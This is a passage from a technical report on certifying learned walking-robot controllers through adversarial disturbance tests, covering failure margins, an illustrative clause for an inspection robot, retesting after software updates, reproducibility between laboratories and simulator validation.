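Testers should also report the smallest disturbance that makes the robot fail. Suppose that two robots pass at 3°, but one falls at 3.2° and the other at 6°. A buyer with an uneven floor would want the second robot, and a bare pass would not distinguish them. If testers multiply every limit by the same factor k, they can define the *failure margin* as

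$$m = \min\{\,k : \text{an adversary limited to } k\varepsilon \text{ and } k\rho \text{ makes the robot fail}\,\}$$

where ε is the largest disturbance the test normally allows and ρ the largest change per time step. A margin of 0.8 means that the robot fails at 80% of the limits. The true margin may be smaller than the reported one, because a better adversary might succeed with a weaker disturbance.

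Shi and colleagues measured something very similar for pushes. They trained one adversary with a randomly varied force limit, which it received as an input, so it learned to attack at many strengths. They then lowered the limit until the robot withstood the attack. Training the robot against an adversary raised the force it could withstand. The smallest force that caused a fall also varied with the terrain, so a robot needs a separate margin for each kind of ground. The extra work is modest because testers don't have to train a new adversary for every strength. But an adversary trained for every strength may be weaker at each one than an adversary trained only for that strength, which would make the robot look more robust than it is.

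### Which robot to test, and how

Testers should evaluate the policy version that the maker will ship, on the hardware it will ship with. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists firmware, control gains, camera placement and payloads among the details that can materially change a result. A higher control gain, for example, makes the motors respond more strongly to the same policy output. Testing the final version causes delay, because it can only begin once development has stopped and must start again after a late correction.

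An evaluation requirement should include both random tests and an adversarial search, with the same limits. The random tests give a failure rate under a stated mix of conditions, which a search cannot provide. They also help to check the adversary, which is faulty if it can't make the robot fall but random disturbances can. Shi and colleagues also consider learned attacks a complement to random variation.

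Both the requirement and the result must state the test budget. Otherwise, a maker could run a short, weak search and truthfully report that it found nothing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for safety benchmarks to specify an evaluation budget for all participants. However, a maker that knows the budget can retrain its robot until it survives that much searching and no more. This is a reason to set a generous budget, and computing time is cheap compared with trials on a real robot.

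Some simulated results need confirmation on hardware. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore warn that a policy with 95% accuracy in the laboratory often drops to 60% in the field, but they cite no study for these figures. Testers should repeat simulated failures to check whether they are real. They should also repeat some of the attacks that the robot survived, because a simulator that is less demanding than real conditions produces false passes. Hardware runs take time and may damage the robot, so testers need to choose the attacks carefully. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping generated failures by cause, since fifty variants of the same stumble do not provide broad coverage. The tester could then repeat one failure from each group.

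The person who runs the search should not work for the team that trained the policy. According to the same survey, independent evaluation matters most when developers choose the scenarios or interpret ambiguous results, and a test of balance involves both. The maker has to pay for the independent tester and may worry about revealing trade secrets. The risk to trade secrets is manageable because the tester needs to run the policy and see the robot's observations but doesn't need the training code or the reward.

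### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative clause applies these principles to the four-legged inspection robot. No standards body has adopted or proposed it. The disturbance limits are the ones Shi and colleagues used against the controller from the DARPA challenge, and the other numbers are invented.

| Element | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| Property | While walking, the robot shall not touch the floor, a wall or an object with any part except its feet. Within any one second, it shall not move more than 0.3 m away from the path it was commanded to follow. |
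| Conditions | Dry, level indoor floor; load of up to 5 kg; released software on released hardware. Disturbances: up to 3° of error in the orientation estimate, 0.5 m/s in the walking command, 0.5 rad/s in the turning command and 15 N on each foot. In 0.02 seconds, each may change by at most a tenth of its maximum. |
| Procedure | A tester independent of the maker runs 3,000 random simulations of 20 seconds each. The tester then trains 20 new adversaries against the released policy, each for 100 million time steps, with all limits scaled by between 0.5 and 1.5. Five of them may disturb only commands and orientation. On the real robot, in a safety harness, the tester runs the five most damaging attacks that it survived in simulation within the limits, and up to five that made it fail. |
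| Measure | Failures in random runs; adversaries that cause a failure within the limits; failure margin; outcome of each hardware run |
| Threshold | No failure within the limits, in simulation or on hardware. The margin has no pass mark, but the tester must report it. |
| Evidence | Digital fingerprint of the software; hardware revision; measurements behind the limits; simulator version; budget and random seed of every adversary; every sequence that caused a failure; sensor logs and video of the hardware runs |

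The rule about straying from the path applies to each second separately because small errors add up. A robot that drifts by 3 cm a second would be 0.3 m off course after ten seconds, even if it never lost its balance. The tester compares the robot's movement with the path set by the disturbed commands, since a robot that obeys a bad command has not stumbled.

Five adversaries may disturb only the robot's commands and orientation because testers cannot accurately reproduce the foot forces outside simulation. Testers can add false commands and orientation errors to the real robot's software and let each adversary respond to the robot's movements.

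The maker also has to support the limit on the rate of change with measurements, recording how quickly errors change as well as how large they become. A limit of a tenth of the maximum every 0.02 seconds lets the orientation error grow by 15° per second and the walking command change by 2.5 m/s². If the estimator on a real robot jumps by 2° when a foot lands hard, the test does not cover that jump, even though 2° is below the maximum.

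Suppose that version 4.2 of the inspection robot's software goes through this procedure. It survives all 3,000 random runs. No adversary makes it fail within the limits, but three succeed with larger disturbances, the smallest at 1.2 times the limits, which means 3.6° of orientation error, 0.6 m/s and 18 N. On hardware, the robot survives the five attacks within the limits. Two of the three successful adversaries used only commands and orientation, so the tester can run them on the robot. One makes it fall, and it recovers from the other. The robot passes, and the certificate could read:

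> Software version 4.2 on hardware revision C met this clause on dry, level indoor floors with loads of up to 5 kg. It did not fail in 3,000 random simulated runs. Twenty adversaries, each trained for 100 million time steps, found no failure within the stated limits. The smallest disturbance known to cause a failure is 1.2 times those limits.

A buyer could easily read too much into 3,000 runs without a failure. By the rule of three, they show that the robot fails in at most 0.1% of runs. But the runs add up to less than 17 hours of walking, so the robot could still fail every five or six hours under the same constant disturbances. The robot would probably do much better in a quiet corridor, but the certifier has no basis for stating a failure rate there.

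Another adversary might still succeed at 0.9 times the limits, which would reduce the margin and overturn the pass. The certificate also doesn't cover errors in the robot's view of the ground. The DARPA controller receives 208 height measurements, which Shi and colleagues did not disturb, although they think such inputs are probably vulnerable too. A force of 15 N on a foot also doesn't represent a person stumbling against the robot's body. For a corridor with people in it, a certifier would need a second clause with measured limits for shoves, and a third for the harm the robot does if it falls.

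If one adversary had succeeded at 0.95 times the limits, the robot would have failed. The maker could then reasonably retrain the policy, improve the estimator and measure new limits, or restrict the robot to a lower speed. Each of these changes the product, so the tester would have to repeat at least part of the test.

### Which changes should reopen certification

An evaluation requirement should cover software updates, because a certificate for version 4.2 is little evidence that version 4.7 is safe. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore observe that safety assurance typically ends when a robot enters service, and call for validation after every update. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that the maker analyse the impact of each safety-relevant change. Minor changes might need only targeted tests, while changes to the robot's body, physical capabilities or core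 behaviour, or to people's exposure to hazards, might need a new evaluation.

This distinction works for most parts of a robot but not for the policy's weights. A programmer who corrects one line of code can often say which behaviour the change affects. Further training adjusts many weights at once, and nobody can tell from the size of the adjustments whether the robot now handles a left turn worse. Any change to the weights should therefore trigger the whole simulated search.

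Training one adversary for a hundred million time steps takes about 23 days of simulated walking, but 4,000 simulated copies of the robot running at normal speed would finish in a little over eight minutes. All 20 adversaries would need less than three hours, plus the computing time for the learning itself. Trials on the real robot take much more of people's time, so makers should look for savings there.

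The other changes call for different responses:

| Change | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Any movement may change | The full simulated search and a sample of hardware runs |
| Reward or training conditions | They affect the robot once it receives a policy trained with them, and may alter its whole gait | The same, with a larger hardware sample |
| Simulator used for the test | Earlier passes may have depended on its errors | The comparison with hardware, then the search if the new simulator gives different results |
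| Sensors or estimator | Errors may become larger, faster or longer-lasting | The measurements behind the limits, then the search |
| Motors, feet, battery or load | The body responds differently to the same policy | The simulator's model of the robot, the search and a larger hardware sample |
| Software that sends commands | Commands may change faster than the test allowed | A check of recorded commands, and the search if they exceed the limits |
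| New site | Floors and traffic may be harder | Site measurements, and the search if they exceed the limits |
| Failure in service within the limits | The certificate may be wrong | An investigation, with the certificate suspended until the tester can explain the failure |

A new simulator is the easiest change to overlook because the robot stays the same. If the old simulator gave the floor slightly too much grip and the new one corrects this, the evidence for the robot's safety becomes weaker, even though the robot is no more dangerous than before.

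A robot can also change without being updated. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve through their own experience, notes that grippers wear and calibration drifts during use. Worn rubber feet would similarly change the inspection robot. The clause therefore needs a maintenance condition. For example, it could require the operator to check foot grip and sensor calibration every 500 hours and take the robot out of service if either is outside the tested range.

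### Keeping the cost of retesting down

Regression tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a practical version for language-model software. The developer keeps a frozen set of important cases and past failures, and runs it automatically whenever an item on a fixed list changes, such as the model version. The developer checks the results for broken constraints and allows the wording to differ. An updated walking robot could likewise place its feet differently as long as it doesn't fall, hit anything or lose much of its safety margin.

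Testers should compare the old and new versions of a policy test by test. Suppose the old policy passes 950 of 1,000 stored tests and the new one passes 970. The new policy may have gained 32 passes but lost 12. If all 12 new failures involve turning left next to a wall, the update has made one part of the route more dangerous. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for learned world models, which predict the results of actions. It runs each test in several configurations and flags any test that passes in fewer of them than before. A flagged test should be investigated before anyone concludes that there is a fault. This is sensible for robots too, because a borderline case can change from pass to fail by chance.

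Stored attacks quickly become outdated as the policy changes. A push timed to catch the old policy on one leg may arrive when the new policy has three feet on the ground, so surviving it proves little. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests choosing test cases that expose flaws in any policy for a task, instead of the particular policy under test. Testers could use such cases to reject a bad version before running a search, but they would still need the search to find the new policy's particular weak points. The paper also notes that an unsolvable test reveals nothing about a policy's quality, so testers should confirm that at least one controller can survive each stored case.

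Makers can also release an update in stages. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm with separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Each new module first went through compatibility checks and isolated tests. It then ran in "shadow" mode, receiving the same inputs as the old module, which still controlled the arm. If the new module passed, it took over under monitoring, and the system could switch back to the old one. The tests included deliberately faulty updates, such as ones that removed the means of stopping safely.

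| | Immediate replacement | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 60% by the final round | None |

The staged process kept out the unsafe updates but lowered task success by about five percentage points, which is a good trade for robots near people. Shadow running also revealed 40% of upgrade regressions that isolated tests did not show. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the abstract reports six rounds with 15 random seeds while the description of the experiments gives eight rounds with five seeds. The team also designed the faults itself, and real updates may fail in ways that its checks don't cover.

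Shadow running would help less with a walking policy. The new policy would receive sensor readings produced by the old policy's steps, and the robot would never take the new policy's steps. Testers could see when the new policy would place a foot somewhere else, but not whether the robot would stay up. The maker would learn more by running the new version on a few robots in a fenced area before updating the rest.

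Switching back to the old software also has limits. In the experiment, it succeeded in 79.8% of the cases in which a new module's behaviour deteriorated after release. Even a successful switch does not undo the injury if the robot has already fallen on someone. Luo and colleagues point out that it does not repair a damaged object either.

During a staged release, a fleet runs several versions at once. Qin and colleagues' benchmark, EmbodiedGovBench, covers upgrades and would measure, among other things, whether a system sends each task to a robot whose version can handle it. Largely the same researchers ran the robot arm experiment, so the benchmark is not independent support for staged release. The idea also applies to certificates. If only version 4.2 is approved for the corridor, the fleet software should keep robots with version 4.3 out of it.

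### Should standards fix thresholds now?

Committees could set pass marks now, or they could agree on test methods and reporting first and add pass marks once they have data. China has already set numerical pass marks for humanoids, while the UN's rules for automated driving rely mainly on audits and safety cases. Prather and Keller want pass marks and test methods to develop together, with pass marks that depend on the user and the application. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also rejects a universal pass mark and leaves the numbers to separate profiles for each field of use.

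The case for waiting to require a specific failure margin is that no one has compared margins with accident records, so nobody knows how well a given margin protects people. A margin of 1.5 may prevent nearly all falls in a warehouse or hardly any. A committee that chose 1.5 today would be guessing, and makers would then design for that number. If it proved wrong, the committee might need years to change it.

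But waiting leaves the decision to the makers, who have the most to gain from a low standard. A maker that certifies its own product could report a margin of 0.4 and still sell the robot. A large buyer could refuse it, but a small warehouse's owner may not know what the number means, and the people walking past the robot have no say in the purchase.

Much of this disagreement goes away if committees treat different thresholds separately. They can set limits on contact force and braking distance now, because injury research and simple physics support the numbers. For balance, they can require that no adversary makes the robot fail within the measured limits. This threshold is based on conditions the robot will meet in its operating domain, so it isn't arbitrary. Committees should wait for data before requiring a margin above 1.

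A threshold at the measured limits would be demanding but probably achievable. The DARPA controller that Shi and colleagues retrained withstood orientation errors of up to 5°, about 1.7 times the limit in the clause. That result covers one robot and a small number of attacks, so a committee can't assume that every maker could match it. The strongest objection to setting the threshold now is that makers would have a reason to measure their limits on unusually smooth floors. The requirement would need to control those measurements as strictly as the test itself, and a buyer should be able to repeat the measurements on site.

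In the meantime, mandatory reporting would produce the missing data. If every certificate included a margin, a test budget and a software version, and operators reported falls together with hours of use, a committee could check after a few years whether robots with larger margins fall less often. It could then set a minimum margin for each kind of site, or drop the measure if it doesn't predict falls.

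## What makes a research attack hard to turn into a repeatable test?

The illustrative clause for the inspection robot helps a certifier only if two competent laboratories that apply it to the same robot reach the same verdict. Researchers seldom have to meet that condition, because they can publish an attack that worked on their own simulator, with settings they adjusted until it did. A test laboratory has to get the same result with different computers and engineers, and a maker whose robot fails will look for reasons to dispute the result.

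### Results depend on the method

The clearest evidence of how much results can vary comes from *fuzz testing*, in which a program generates and mutates many test inputs to provoke failures. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzz-testing methods with plain random testing on three simulated tasks, each with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In MountainCar, an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and in CARLA, a car drives through city traffic. Each method had 12 hours per task on the same hardware, and the team repeated every experiment five times with different random seeds.

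The table gives the average number of distinct crashes each method found. The last column gives the standard deviation over the five repetitions in CARLA, as a share of the average.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Spread in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 55% |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 5% |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 68% |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 9% |
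| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 67% |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 42% |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but the standard deviation across its repeated runs in CARLA was about 160 crashes. A laboratory whose run fell one standard deviation below the average would find about 131, fewer than random testing usually finds. The same team did all the runs on the same simulator and machines, so a second laboratory would probably add more variation.

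Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because it spends no computing time on choosing its tests. It did well here but badly in the push experiments by Shi and colleagues, probably for two reasons. The BipedalWalker policy failed in 1.6% of random set-ups, so random tests could easily find failures. These programs also vary only the set-up at the start of a run, such as the terrain, so they don't have to time a series of pushes.

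The ranking also depends on whether the budget is set in hours or in test runs. On BipedalWalker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests ended in a crash, against 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing. MDPFuzz found more crashes in 12 hours because it ran nearly three times as many tests as QDFuzz. If a standard allowed 100,000 tests and these rates held, QDFuzz would come first with about 5,600 crashes and MDPFuzz second with about 3,300. A budget in test runs is the better choice for a standard, because results under a budget in hours depend on the speed of the computer.

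The six methods provoked crashes from almost entirely different starting conditions. Some of this difference was inevitable, since SeqDivFuzz's 97 crashes on BipedalWalker can come from at most 97 starting conditions. Still, a laboratory that used only one method would miss most of what the others found, and might find the same problem repeatedly. When the team grouped the CARLA crashes by how the car behaved, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into only two groups on average and G-Model's into about ten.

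A standard could make an attack more repeatable by specifying the method, its settings and the number of repetitions. Kang and colleagues recommend combining a fast method with one that looks for variety, and a standard could require both. But the standard might then keep requiring those methods after better ones appeared. A replication study of MDPFuzz found that simplified versions often beat the original, so a committee that had adopted the original would soon have required an inferior test.

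Two laboratories using the same method can still disagree by chance. If each newly trained adversary has a 3% chance of finding a robot's weak spot, a laboratory that trains 20 adversaries finds it 46% of the time, and two such laboratories disagree about half the time. If each trains 150 adversaries, they disagree only about 2% of the time. The laboratory that found the failure can easily settle such a disagreement by sending the other the exact sequence that caused it. A standard could therefore give a failure that another laboratory has replayed precedence over any number of searches that found nothing.

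### How laboratories learn to agree

Other industries settle such questions with an *interlaboratory study*, in which several laboratories run the same test on matching samples. The organisers separate two sources of variation:

$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2$$

The *repeatability*, s_r, is the standard deviation of repeated results within one laboratory, and s_L is the standard deviation of the laboratories' long-run averages. Together they give the *reproducibility*, s_R. If results follow a bell curve, two single results from different laboratories differ by less than about 2.8 s_R in 95% of cases. ASTM's practice for such studies, E691, requires at least six laboratories.

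Suppose that six laboratories measure the inspection robot's failure margin, the smallest multiple of the disturbance limits at which an adversary makes it fail. If s_r is 0.05 and s_L is 0.12, then s_R is 0.13, and the results from two laboratories could differ by up to 0.36. A robot with a margin of 1.2 in one laboratory could then score 0.84 in another and fail. These figures are invented because, as far as the published record shows, nobody has run such a study on adversarial tests of walking robots. A committee needs measured values before it can decide how much weight to give a difference in margins.

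A learned policy has one advantage as a sample, which is that every laboratory can receive an identical copy of the file. A committee could use these copies to study the simulated search before anyone ships a robot. Agreement between laboratories would not prove their results correct, because laboratories that use the same faulty simulator will make the same error.

Estimates of a failure rate can also be hard to repeat. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, repeated the adversarial traffic test by Feng, Yan and colleagues 100 times on the same simulated car and got 100 different estimates of its crash rate. The number of runs also varied, from a maximum of almost 90,000 for one driving program to about 4,000 for another. Both problems come from the common rule of stopping once the estimate appears to have settled.

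Capito and colleagues instead calculate the number of runs in advance. They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals and report the midpoint of the interval that contains the estimate. Two laboratories that measure 0.139 and 0.141 would then normally report the same number, unless a boundary lies between them. Because the reported number depends on where the boundaries lie, the organiser shifts them by a random amount. All the laboratories share this amount as a secret code so that their results match.

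On a simulated two-legged robot called Rabbit, this method gave the same estimate in all 35 repetitions for each of two controllers. Under the usual stopping rule, the estimates varied, and the controllers' ranking reversed in 35 of 1,225 possible comparisons.

The cost is accuracy. The Rabbit test took 10,939 runs and guaranteed only that the estimate was within 20 percentage points of the truth. That is useless for a robot that may fall once in 1,000 runs. In the simplest version of the method, testers need

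$$n = \frac{4\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\tau^2(\beta-2\epsilon)^2}$$

runs, where τ is the permitted error, ε the chance of a larger error and β the permitted chance that two laboratories report different numbers. With ε at 1% and β at 40%, an error of 0.2 takes about 1,800 runs and an error of 0.001 about 73 million. Coarse reporting therefore suits frequent failures. For rare falls, a laboratory can more usefully report whether the robot passed a fixed limit, with the number of runs behind that verdict.

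### The precedent of the response robots

Different laboratories can already repeat the tests for response robots. The US measurement institute NIST develops these tests, and ASTM adopts them as standards. Users, developers and test administrators have an equal say in each one. Every test includes a procedure, a metric and an apparatus that others can reproduce cheaply. For mobility, the apparatus may be a set of ramps, a bed of gravel or a flight of stairs. NIST says results from different sites and dates can be compared directly.

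NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) lists tests at several stages of development: 20 finished standards, 11 methods in balloting and 8 prototypes. Teams also face reproducible tests of this kind in competitions such as the RoboCupRescue Robot League (2023), which derives them from real emergencies. When many teams build the same obstacle from the same drawings, they are likely to expose ambiguous instructions.

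NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) sets a simple pass rule. To show 80% reliability with 80% confidence, a robot must complete 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with one or 30 with three. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since eight faultless runs already give 83% confidence. Reliability of 80% may be acceptable for a robot climbing an obstacle in a collapsed building, but not for one that has to stay upright beside a person.

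A robotics committee could copy the apparatus, procedure and metric. For an adversarial search, the apparatus would be a software package containing the simulator, the adversary's training program and the disturbance limits. This package would be even easier to copy than a wooden ramp. But a ramp presents the same slope to every robot, while an adversary learns different pushes for each one. Two robots that pass have therefore faced different tests, so the committee needs another way to show that the tests were equally hard.

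### A push that every laboratory can reproduce

The physical half of a balance test needs an apparatus too. The researcher Bowen Weng, quoted in ASTM's magazine (Ervin, 2023), lists kicking a legged robot, poking it with a stick and dragging it by a rope among the usual ways of disturbing it. None of these is repeatable. In June 2023, ASTM registered a proposal for a standard test, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), with Weng as technical contact.

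In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) used a compressed-air machine from injury research to drive a 6.4 kg ram into the chest of Digit, a humanoid, as it walked on the spot. Between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s, the ram's speed stayed within 0.1 m/s of the speed predicted from the air pressure. An exoskeleton test in ISO's *Robotics* (2026) similarly removes human variation by putting the device on a dummy robot instead of a person.

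A standard should specify the impactor's momentum rather than its force. Average force is momentum divided by the duration of the contact, and the duration depends partly on how the robot gives way. At 4 m/s the impactor carries 25.6 kg·m/s of momentum. A robot that stops it in 0.05 seconds experiences an average force of 512 newtons, while one that takes 0.1 seconds experiences 256. To deliver the same average force to both, a laboratory would have to hit the second robot with more momentum.

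Even when the push was repeatable, the outcome of a single hit depended partly on luck, because Digit's feet were at different points in the stride. One controller recovered from an impact at 3.214 m/s but fell at 3.216 m/s, and the manufacturer's own controller fell at 3.89 m/s but recovered at 4.23 m/s. Weng and colleagues argue that forcing every robot into the same phase of its stride would be unfair.

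Laboratories can deal with this by measuring the proportion of falls at each momentum, but that takes many hits. If a robot falls half the time at a given momentum, the proportion in ten hits has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so one laboratory could easily report 40% and another 70%. The study used only 36 hits in total on three controllers, which was enough to demonstrate the apparatus but not to rank the controllers reliably.

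### Grading an adversary

A certificate for an adversarial test has to state how strong the adversary was, but researchers have no agreed unit for measuring that strength. Security certifiers have worked on a similar problem for decades. *Common Criteria* is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Its evaluators can't show that a product withstands every attack, so they establish how capable an attacker would have to be to break it.

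Security evaluators call the effort an attack requires its *attack potential*. Under JIL's guidance for one class of hardware, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, they consider the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise and knowledge of the product, the equipment, access to samples and the window of opportunity. They score finding the attack and carrying it out separately, then add the two scores. PSA Certified (2024), a scheme for the chips in connected devices, also counts time, expertise and knowledge.

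The categories of attack potential, from lowest to highest, are Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High, and each evaluation level refers to one of them. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification scheme, gives the example of a level that assures resistance to Basic attackers. The evaluator must also report remaining weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could use, but need not consider attacks that require more than Enhanced-Basic potential. A buyer therefore learns which attacks the product resisted and which ones the evaluator did not have to consider.

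Most of the factors have a counterpart for a walking robot:

| Factor | What an evaluator could record for a robot |
|---|---|
| Time | Simulated time steps per adversary, and the number of adversaries |
| Expertise | The training algorithm and its settings, and the hours an engineer spent adjusting them |
| Knowledge | What the adversary receives: commands only, all the robot's sensor readings, or the policy's weights as well |
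| Access | Runs allowed on a copy of the policy and on the real robot |
| Equipment | The simulator, and physical devices such as an impactor |

A committee could define grades of attack effort. On an invented scale, grade 1 might mean five adversaries with 10 million time steps each, and grade 2 might mean the illustrative clause's 20 adversaries with 100 million steps each. Grade 3 might add access to the policy's weights and a week of an expert's time. European security certifiers already fix effort in advance. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) summarises a methodology that defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task.

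The effort spent on an attack is a poor measure of its strength. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary with the wrong reward, and training converged without the adversary ever making the robot fall, so ten times the budget might not have helped. A laboratory could test its adversary on a set of reference policies with known weaknesses. If the adversary misses a weakness that others have found with the same budget, the laboratory has to fix the adversary before testing anyone's product.

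A theoretical result limits what such a check can guarantee. *On the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing of Robots* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) adapts a theorem from optimisation to compare testing strategies that sample the same starting conditions and disturbances in a different order or with different frequencies. On average over all possible systems, these strategies need the same number of runs. A strategy that finds failures quickly in some robots must therefore find them slowly in other possible systems.

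The theorem treats every conceivable system as equally likely, including systems in which similar conditions have unrelated outcomes. Real robots obey mechanics, so a push that nearly topples one suggests that similar pushes may topple it. The theorem also doesn't cover adversaries that react to the robot and so explore different conditions, as learned ones do. But it is still a good reason to choose reference policies that resemble the product, because an adversary that worked well against four-legged robots may be weak against a humanoid.

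Weng and colleagues also found that a robot that survives a supposedly harder test may still fail an easier one. They propose comparing adversaries by the set of states in which the robot remains almost always safe, because a stronger adversary leaves a smaller set. Checking a proposed set can take only a few hundred runs, but finding one is hard. Dividing each of the simple walking controller's 48 inputs into just two ranges produces about 280 trillion combinations.

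The comparison with security also fails because a robot can meet a disturbance, such as a wet floor, without any attacker. An expensive attack on a smart card is less worrying because fewer criminals can afford it, but a push sequence that took an adversary two billion time steps to find could still occur every week in a busy corridor. In a robot standard, the grade should therefore measure only how thoroughly the tester searched. A failure within the disturbance limits should count however hard it was to find.

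### Failures that no controller could avoid

A search for failures may return scenarios that would defeat any controller, and the robot's maker will object if these count as failures. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more robust policy completed the same scenario, which proved that the task was possible. The second policies for MountainCar and BipedalWalker had no failures in random tests, and the one for CARLA failed 2.5% of the time.

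This check can prove that a scenario is possible but not that it is impossible, because a third policy might complete a scenario that the second one fails. Suppose a search finds 100 failures, 30 of them in impossible scenarios. If the second policy also fails in 14 of the other 70, the tester keeps 56 genuine failures and wrongly discards 14. The 2.5% failure rate in CARLA understates this risk, because a search selects difficult scenarios. The discarded failures are also likely to include the hardest genuine ones, and those caused by weaknesses that both policies learned from similar training.

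The loss has little effect on a comparison of fuzz-testing methods, which requires only a fair count, but it is serious when the pass mark is zero failures, because a robot could pass if the checking policy shares the robot's only weakness. Testers can reduce this risk by using several checking policies with different designs and keeping a record of every disputed scenario.

The checking policy must also work with the same body and the same false sensor readings. If it receives the robot's true orientation, it may stay up in a scenario that no controller could survive with a 3° error in that reading. When a reactive adversary times a sequence of pushes to one robot's stride, the same sequence will often be harmless to another, so the checking policy may survive it by luck. Testers should therefore also train new adversaries against the checking policy. If the new adversaries topple it just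 as easily within the same limits, those limits may exceed what the robot's body can withstand.

For simple shoves, mechanics can supply a bound without any second policy. In the single-mass model of a humanoid with its mass at 0.9 m, the distance D from the supporting foot to the capture point grows by a factor of about 2.7 during a step of 0.3 seconds. If the longest step is 0.6 m, the distance after one step is 2.7D − 0.6. The robot can recover only if this is less than D:

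$$2.7D - 0.6 < D, \qquad D < 0.35\ \text{m}$$

A shove creates that distance if it changes the robot's speed by about 1.2 m/s, which for a 66 kg humanoid is a change in momentum of about 77 kg·m/s. If the shove is harder, each step leaves the robot further off balance, whatever the policy does. Real robots can also swing their arms and bend at the hips, so a standard would need to set the limit somewhat higher.

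An 80 kg person walking at 1.5 m/s has 120 kg·m/s of momentum, so somebody who stumbles into this humanoid could knock it over regardless of its training. A researcher would discard that scenario because they would learn nothing about the policy from it. A certifier should keep it if such collisions can happen in the operating domain, because a person under the falling robot is hurt whether or not a better policy could have prevented the fall. The maker would have to change the robot's body or keep people away. A safety test should exclude a scenario as impossible only if it falls outside the measured limits.

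### Simulators that are wrong and robots that break

An adversarial search finds a simulator's mistakes disproportionately often, because it looks for unusual conditions, where the simulator is often least accurate. Suppose a simulator wrongly shows a fall in one condition out of 1,000, while the real robot falls in one out of 10,000. A search that finds both kinds equally easily would return ten false failures for every true one, even though the simulator is right in 99.9% of conditions. The manufacturer could then spend months training its robot to handle errors that exist only in the simulator.

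Testers therefore have to validate the simulator near the edge of falling, not only in ordinary walking. They can first compare how quickly the simulated and real motors respond and how much the feet grip, then compare whole movements. For example, a laboratory could hit the robot with the impactor's ram, simulate the same impact, and compare the lean, the speed of the body and the timing of the next step.

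Weng and colleagues say that simulated pushes are often unrealistic. The force may keep pointing in the same direction while the body turns, or follow a regular pattern that no collision produces. In their experiments, the ram that hit the robot slowed down differently depending on the robot's controller. A simulator can include this interaction if it models the ram as a moving body, but not if it applies forces from a preset list.

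A committee would also have to specify how much the simulator and the real robot may disagree. If the simulated robot leans 8° after an impact and the real one leans 9°, the error may not matter when the robot is far from falling, but it may determine the outcome when the robot is close to falling. One workable rule would be to replay a sample of simulated falls and survivals on hardware, and accept the simulator only if the outcomes match often enough. Before those hardware tests, a second simulator built on different physics software can filter out many false failures, but not those caused by assumptions both simulators share.

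A real robot does not behave exactly the same way every time, so replaying an attack once proves little. If an attack topples the robot in 60% of hardware runs, a single run has a 40% chance of missing the problem, and running it three times cuts that to about 6%. Repeated trials are also risky because each fall can damage the robot. The team with the impactor padded Digit with foam and tethered it loosely to an overhead rail, so it never hit the ground. They raised the air pressure gradually and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row.

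Such precautions are necessary, but they change what a laboratory measures. Because the rail prevented complete falls, researchers had to rely on the operator's judgment and the recorded movements to decide whether the robot would have fallen. Two laboratories could judge a deep stagger differently, so a standard needs a numerical criterion, such as counting a fall when the safety rope carries more than a tenth of the robot's weight.

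The stopping rule also affects the result. The three controllers received 9, 13 and 14 impacts, and the one that fell twice early had the fewest. A robot that recovers from 70% of impacts at a given speed has a 9% chance of falling in both of its first two trials. If testing ended there, the record would show two falls in two attempts. A standard can allow early stopping only if it fixes the rule in advance and uses statistics that account for it, as the sequential tests for comparing robot policies do. It could also let the laboratory repair the robot and finish the planned trials at a lower speed.

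### Tests that makers can train for

Once a test is public, makers will train their robots to pass it. Kang and colleagues measured the possible effect by training the BipedalWalker policy further on the crashes each method had found, then running all six methods again. The table shows how the number of crashes changed for four of the retrained policies.

| Crashes used for retraining | Found by the same method | Found by random testing | Found by MDPFuzz |
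|---|---|---|---|
| From QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% | +30.7% |
| From CureFuzz | No change | +47.8% | +26.1% |
| From MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% | −19.5% |
| From SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | −6.7% |

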